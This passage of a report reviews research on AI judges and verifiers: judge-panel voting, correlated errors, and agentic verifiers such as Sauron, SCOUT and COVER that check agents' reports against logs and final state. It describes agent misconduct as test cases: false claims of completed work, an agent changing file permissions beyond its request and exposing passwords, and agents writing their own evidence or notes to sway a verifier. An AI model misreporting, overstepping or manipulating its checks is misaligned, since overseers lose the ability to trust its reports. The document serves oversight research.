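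A majority vote accepted a comment if at least eight of the fourteen judges called it valid. At first, 9.7% of the votes were missing because judges had returned them in the wrong format or misquoted the comment. A missing vote worked like a vote against the comment, since it didn't count towards the eight. Matching misquoted comments and standardising the labels reduced the missing votes to 3.5%, and the largest error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points.

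Majority voting makes detection worse when each judge misses most faults. If three independent judges each catch 25% of invalid comments, at least two of them will catch a given invalid comment only about 16% of the time. In the actual panel, the majority caught 19.2% of the invalid comments.

Jain and colleagues' second method, a minority veto, rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. A missing vote doesn't count as a veto, so formatting errors matter much less. After the repairs, the veto's largest error was 2.8 points. The researchers chose four as the threshold by checking against the human labels, so this method also needs some labelled examples.

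The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were good partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. In 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, it would accept about 52 invalid comments and reject about 42 valid ones, so the estimated share would be only one point too high. Such estimates are useful for comparing models, but a student would still see most of the invalid comments.

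The third method uses regression instead of voting on individual comments. It starts with the share of each model's comments that each judge accepted, then finds the success rates and judge error rates that best fit all 196 shares under the pass-rate equation. Human labels for some of the models anchor the estimates. Without them, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the judges' leniency biased the estimates.

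| Method | Error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, with missing votes | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairs | 4.8 points |
| Four-vote veto, after repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 points |

The last two rows aren't fully comparable. The veto's 2.8 points is the worst result among six models, while the regression's 1.2 points is an average over six tests, each on the one model whose labels the researchers had held back. The regression probably estimates success rates better, because with labels for at least four models, it beat the best panel even with the worst choice of labelled models. But it assumes that error rates are constant, which wasn't true in Fiedler's biology test.

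### How many votes a panel really has

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the panel costs three times as much as a single judge.

Jain and colleagues' judges were far from independent. If fourteen independent judges each flagged 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of the invalid comments and reject about 0.2% of the valid ones. The actual veto caught 31% of the invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so no voting rule could catch them.

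Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine judges from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

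Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled data, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for a developer who has none. But agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were wrong 9.1% of the time even when all nine agreed.

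Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

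The results from RuVerBench look more encouraging. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models fail in different ways, which is true of most of their errors. But independent judges with the same accuracy would overlap by only about 4% to 7% on reports and 7% to 13% on trajectories, depending on how one counts overlap. The models therefore share more errors than chance would produce, though a vote among them should remove many of the errors they don't share.

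When panels help, the gains are usually modest. Combining six judges raised paired discrimination on the planted clinical faults from 0.81 to about 0.85. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how positive or how toxic a sentence was, averaging three different models reduced the bias of a typical rating by about 35%, because some models rate too high and others too low. Averaging three models that all rated too high would have helped little.

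Taking the majority of one model's repeated verdicts removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time, the majority verdict will contain the same mistake. Pavlíček and colleagues asked their 9B judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and the majority got 196 claims right instead of 186. On RuVerBench, the benefit of repeated votes levelled off after three to five.

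Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that changing a panel's composition altered the outcomes of 18.5% of pairwise comparisons, compared with a panel balanced across model families. Judges from all four families they tested favoured answers from their own family. A mixed panel can reduce this preference, as Pombal and colleagues' panel did for some models. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet tested whether combining judges makes training rewards more reliable.

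### A panel without the payment record

Suppose fourteen judges review the kettle shop's refund cases and see only the customer's request and the agent's reply. If a failed payment leaves no trace in the reply, the identical-input argument applies to the panel under any voting rule, because the judges see the same text in either case. Replacing a majority vote with a four-vote veto would only make the panel flag more refunds, whether or not the payments had failed.

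The judges may still disagree. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge without the deciding evidence must rely on its prior beliefs. Different models may have different beliefs about how often refunds fail, so their disagreement would not show whether this customer's $40 refund failed. If they all agree, the shop may mistake a shared assumption for confirmation.

Giving panel members different roles doesn't make up for missing evidence either. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant evidence, their role-based panels still gave verdicts on between 7% and 14% of the claims, the same range as the single judges. When the evidence was present, using an auditor from another model family didn't make the panel's verdicts more reliable.

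Showing the payment record to one panel member could help, but only if the voting rule lets that member's verdict change the result. Under a majority vote, thirteen judges that read only a convincing reply could outvote the one that saw the record of the failed payment.

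## Verifiers that look for the missing evidence

The kettle shop could give one judge access to the payment database instead of asking more judges to read the same reply. You et al. call a judge that can gather evidence in this way an Agent-as-a-Judge. An ordinary judge gives a verdict on a fixed input in one step. An agentic judge chooses an action, such as opening a file or querying a database, adds the result to a record of what it has found, and repeats this until it can give a verdict. For the kettle, it might search the payments for the customer's order, find an entry for $40, and open it to see whether the payment went through. The definition also covers judges that follow a fixed list of checks, but not models that only vote on the same text.

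The identical-input argument doesn't apply to such a judge, but the judge still has to make the right query and draw the right conclusion from the result. On benchmarks that mostly measure agreement with human preferences, You and colleagues found uneven gains from agentic judging, and they call for separate tests of how reliably judges find evidence.

### A house-fund report, checked claim by claim

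Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a verifier called Sauron, built for long tasks with many requirements. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. The run behind that short reply has 51 recorded events, and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these three:

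- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data.
- The assistant consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total.

The savings goal is in the final state of the environment, and the order of the assistant's actions appears only in the trajectory. Checking the Amazon total requires both.

A model called the investigator starts with the request, the criteria, an excerpt of the reply and a short summary of the run. It has to use queries to get everything else. It uses broad queries to find the relevant place and targeted ones to read it, and each query returns a limited amount of text. For the savings goal, it finds the entry and reads $20,000. For the Amazon total, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the assistant had retrieved. It then reuses the Chase lookup it has already found and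 confirms that the lookup came before the report.

The investigator must submit each finding as a claim with an exact source location, rather than base a verdict on its own impression of what it read. A separate component then fetches the content at that location. A program checks exact claims, such as the $20,000 figure. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes the overspending to one-off purchases. It receives only the claim and the cited passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. In the example, Sauron rejects a claim that the assistant emailed the report because it can't retrieve the cited source.

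The investigator then proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. The savings goal is met, and the Amazon criterion is unmet. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the claims and their locations, so a person who doubts the Amazon verdict can open both sources and compare the totals.

Claims that something didn't happen need a wider check. An empty search result proves little, because the investigator may have searched for the wrong word. To establish that the assistant never used a certain tool, Sauron reads the complete list of tool calls.

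### Results on human labels and planted faults

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria. Two people graded every criterion and agreed on 95%, and a third settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, and the F1 scores measure how well each verifier found those.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96. The best rivals, Gandalf and Archipelago, which can inspect the final state but not the trajectory, scored 0.92. Autorubric, which reads only the request and the reply, scored 0.65. It marked 557 met criteria as unmet and 131 unmet criteria as met, so most of its errors were probably false alarms.

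Access to evidence mattered more than the strength of the model. Sauron scored 0.91 with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and cost $7.80 for all 100 runs, while Autorubric cost $76 with GPT-5.6 Sol and did far worse. Gandalf also achieved most of Sauron's improvement over Autorubric, so most of that improvement came from seeing the final state. Sauron's lead over Gandalf was larger on the 411 criteria about the agent's process (0.97 against 0.90) than on the criteria about outcomes (0.96 against 0.93).

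Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. In 48 of these cases, it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, it rejected a billing date given as "May 22" because the criterion included the year. All but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed, so more searching wouldn't have settled them.

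The second test used 637 pairs of runs, each pair having a faulty version and a clean one. The 13 kinds of fault included deleted tool calls, false claims of having done something, and values in the final state that no longer matched the agent's report.

| Verifier | Evidence beyond the reply | Detection rate | False alarms | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
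| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Autorubric with trajectory | Trajectory | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Gandalf with trajectory | Final state and trajectory | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |

### Why the full trajectory didn't close the gap

Access to the trajectory helped Gandalf and Autorubric a great deal, but Sauron still scored higher. The gaps were largest on faults that made the trajectory and the final state disagree, such as when the researchers changed a stored value but not the agent's report of it. On these cases, Sauron's paired discrimination was 0.90, while Gandalf's was −0.27 and Autorubric's was −0.94, even with the full trajectory.

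Autorubric's score is misleading because the test counts an abstention as a mistake on both the faulty and clean versions, so a judge that always abstained would score −1. Autorubric had no access to the final state, so it should have received the same text for both versions and scored about zero. It probably lost most of its points by abstaining, which was reasonable without that evidence.

Gandalf's failure is more informative because Gandalf could read both sources. A verifier may have both the agent's report and the value that contradicts it, yet never compare them. The prompt for Sauron's investigator includes an instruction to look for such contradictions, while Gandalf kept its standard instructions. Some of Sauron's lead may therefore come from that instruction rather than from its system of claims and receipts.

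Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron one at a time, on a smaller set of 860 criteria. Removing the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. Replacing the limited queries with the whole trajectory in the investigator's input raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost, so the limited queries save money but don't improve accuracy.

Tools can also fail to help when the verifier doesn't know what to look for. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that look for unsafe actions by computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Two verifiers with tools for inspecting the computer after the run had F1 scores of 29% and 39% at finding unsafe runs. A judge that only read the recorded actions and screenshots scored 69%.

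The SCOUT verifier scored 75%. It first lists possible risks in a separate model call without tools, then investigates them. When the same model did both in response to a single prompt, the score fell to 53%. In one run, an agent changed the permissions of far more files than the user had asked for. The screenshots didn't show which files, but SCOUT inspected the computer and found that private files, including stored passwords, had become readable by everyone. The comparison between verifiers is rough because each verifier with tools judged fresh runs of the agent.

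### Screenshots and obstacles the agent can't control

Sometimes an agent does everything right and still fails, for instance because the product is sold out. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore give each run two grades. The process score is the share of points the agent earned on the criteria that applied. The outcome grade is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site demands a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Avoidable mistakes, such as giving up after one attempt or claiming success without evidence, lower the process score.

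The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before examining the run. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each, so it is less likely to miss a brief but important moment in a long run. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. In one run, the agent copied the name of a face wash as "Caron" when the screen showed "Cardon", and the verifier deducted a point. A further step checks for actions the user never asked for, such as adding a warranty to the cart.

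Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier's outcome grades on 106 web runs that outside annotators had labelled. The table restates their error rates in this report's terms and adds Youden's index.

| Verifier and model | False passes | False alarms | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
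| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

The Universal Verifier had by far the fewest false passes, but it rejected nearly a third of successful runs. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the false-alarm rates are rough estimates. On another 140 runs, which the researchers had used to develop the verifier, it passed 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes.

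Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model, but the table only partly supports this. Switching WebVoyager from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised its index by 0.26, which left it just 0.07 behind the Universal Verifier. On the development runs, the corresponding gap was 0.21.

The verifier agreed with people on outcomes with a kappa of 0.58, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.53 to 0.57). But its agreement with the judgments annotators made before seeing its output was only 0.39. This rose to 0.63 after they read its reasons and changed about 17% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The reasons may have helped annotators notice failures they had missed, or may have led some of them to judge more strictly.

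### When the search finds nothing

Even a verifier with good tools may not find the evidence it needs. The payment service might be offline, or a web page might no longer load. Three systems handle this in different ways.

| System | Rule when evidence is missing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Mark the criterion unmet and record that evidence was missing | False alarm |
| SCOUT | Don't treat a lack of proof that the agent acted as proof of failure | False pass |
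| EverydayBench | Record the claim as unverified and let a later judge weigh it | False pass, if the claim was essential |

Sauron has no option to abstain. If the investigator uses up its query budget, every undecided criterion counts as unmet. This default will reject some correct work, though it caused only two of the 65 disagreements with human labels. It can also cause a false pass when a criterion describes misconduct, such as changing a subscription without permission, because "unmet" then means that the agent did nothing wrong. The note about missing evidence at least lets a developer find these cases.

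SCOUT's prompt for checking whether the agent completed the task contains the sentence "Absence of proof that the agent acted is NOT proof of failure." According to the surrounding text, the verifier should judge by the final state, whoever brought it about. Suppose the payment database shows the $40 refund, but nothing shows who issued it. SCOUT's rule favours a pass, which is right if the shop only cares that the customer got her money. But if a human colleague issued the refund and the shop wanted to know whether the agent could, the pass would be false.

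Under the same prompt, the verifier must also be extremely cautious before declaring success, and it can answer only success or failure. It's unclear what it should do if it can't determine the final state. Chen and colleagues removed whole stages of SCOUT in their tests, so the results don't show the effect of this one sentence.

*EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests agents on everyday web tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75. A checker opens the web pages that the agent cites. If a page doesn't load, the checker records the claim as unverified rather than false. Another model receives these findings when it scores the finished work, and a task can pass even if some claims remain unverified. This avoids rejecting a good answer because of one broken link. But if that link was the only evidence that the bag cost less than $75,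 a pass may be wrong.

Recording a claim as "unverified" distinguishes it from a false one, but someone still has to decide how much to penalize an unchecked claim. The right penalty depends on how often the work fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Which rules a program can check

A program can look up a payment with less computation than a model, and it won't misread the amount. But someone first has to decide which rules a program can check. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. A program used to make that decision might approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

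*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can make this division themselves. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, sorted 832 conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgment. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (kappa 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on conditions taken from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance (kappa 0.20 to 0.50).

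No model was consistently the most cautious. GPT-4o wrongly classified only 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgment as checkable by a program, but it made that mistake on 71% of such conditions in a real credit agent's rules. The models are old and newer ones may do better, although a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the agent's rules, with an error rate of 92%. These error rates depend on reference labels, which came from another model for the regulatory text. The models' low agreement with each other was measured without labels.

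Rhodes tried a safeguard on conditions from the EU AI Act, writing a program for each condition and keeping it only if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge. Programs that matched the judge on practice cases usually matched it on new ones too. Agreement on new cases rose from 30% in the group with the lowest practice agreement to 77% in the group with the highest. But matching the judge was a poor guide to whether a program could determine whether the condition was met.

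Rhodes writes that the share of checkable conditions "does not move" between the groups, which overstates the result. The share was 56% in the lowest group and 79% in the highest, though it didn't rise steadily. The highest group had 43 conditions, and for 16 of them the judge had given the same verdict in every case, which a program can easily match. Among the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. With so few conditions, that difference could be chance. There is also a plausible reason to expect no benefit, since a program that copies the judge will reproduce any blind spot the judge shares with the models that sort the conditions.

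Rhodes's own procedure, COVER, tests the program instead of asking for another opinion. Several models first nominate conditions that look checkable. A model then writes a check for each, and the check has to pass four tests:

- It can't simply hand the whole question back to a model.
- It must read fields that the agent has no power to write.
- Its verdict must change when the tester changes a relevant field.
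- Its verdict must stay the same when the tester rewords the record without changing the facts.

One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a program that checked the rule by reading the field would only confirm the agent's own account. COVER rejects such a check. The third test would also catch the generated checkers that rejected every solution, since no change to the record would alter their verdict.

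The evidence that COVER works is thin. Rhodes tested it on 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, with 36 synthetic records of the agent's actions.

| Method | Conditions given to a program | Wrongly given to a program | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% |
| COVER's tests | 20 | 3 | 85.0% |

COVER made fewer mistakes mainly because it handed over fewer conditions. It removed 27% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56% for simple agreement, and missed the target Rhodes had set. It did reject five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable, so the tests caught some shared mistakes. The tests can't show that a check covers the whole rule, however. One of the agent's rules has three requirements, and its check covered only one.

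### Costs and remaining failures

Searching can cost less than reading. Sauron cost about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% less than Gandalf, and SCOUT used about a third as many tokens as the judge that read every screenshot. The saving disappears when the verifier has to rule out a fault anywhere in the record. On TRAIL, a collection of real agent errors, Sauron had to check each trajectory for 21 kinds of error and cost about twice as much as judges that used only one or two model calls.

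Sauron was also less accurate on TRAIL, with an F1 of 0.53 on general assistant tasks and 0.68 on programming tasks. The best rivals scored 0.46 and 0.61. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.96, because TRAIL provides no final state and its kinds of error are harder to tell apart than met and unmet criteria. Still, they give reason to doubt that Sauron would detect 97% of natural faults.

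Evidence can also change between the agent's work and the check. Huang and colleagues later regraded the same finished work using the live versions of the cited pages. The average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and to 61% after 30, because prices and other details had changed. Similarly, the kettle shop reverses the customer's refund if she doesn't return the kettle within 14 days, so a verifier that checks the database in the third week may conclude that the agent never paid her. It would need the payment history as well as the current balance.

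The checker can misread a page even when the page loads. Huang and colleagues took claims that the checker had confirmed and planted 472 errors in them, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. The checker caught 91% of the errors, but it also flagged 12% of 120 unaltered claims.

An agent can also write some of the evidence itself. It may leave a note saying the task is complete in a file that the verifier will search. Sauron's prompt warns against relying on the agent's own account, but Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway the verifier could still mislead its model-based checks. They planted faults that imitate cheating and didn't train an agent against Sauron, so Sauron's 2% false-alarm rate and 97% detection rate don't show how well it would perform against an agent that had learned what it checks.
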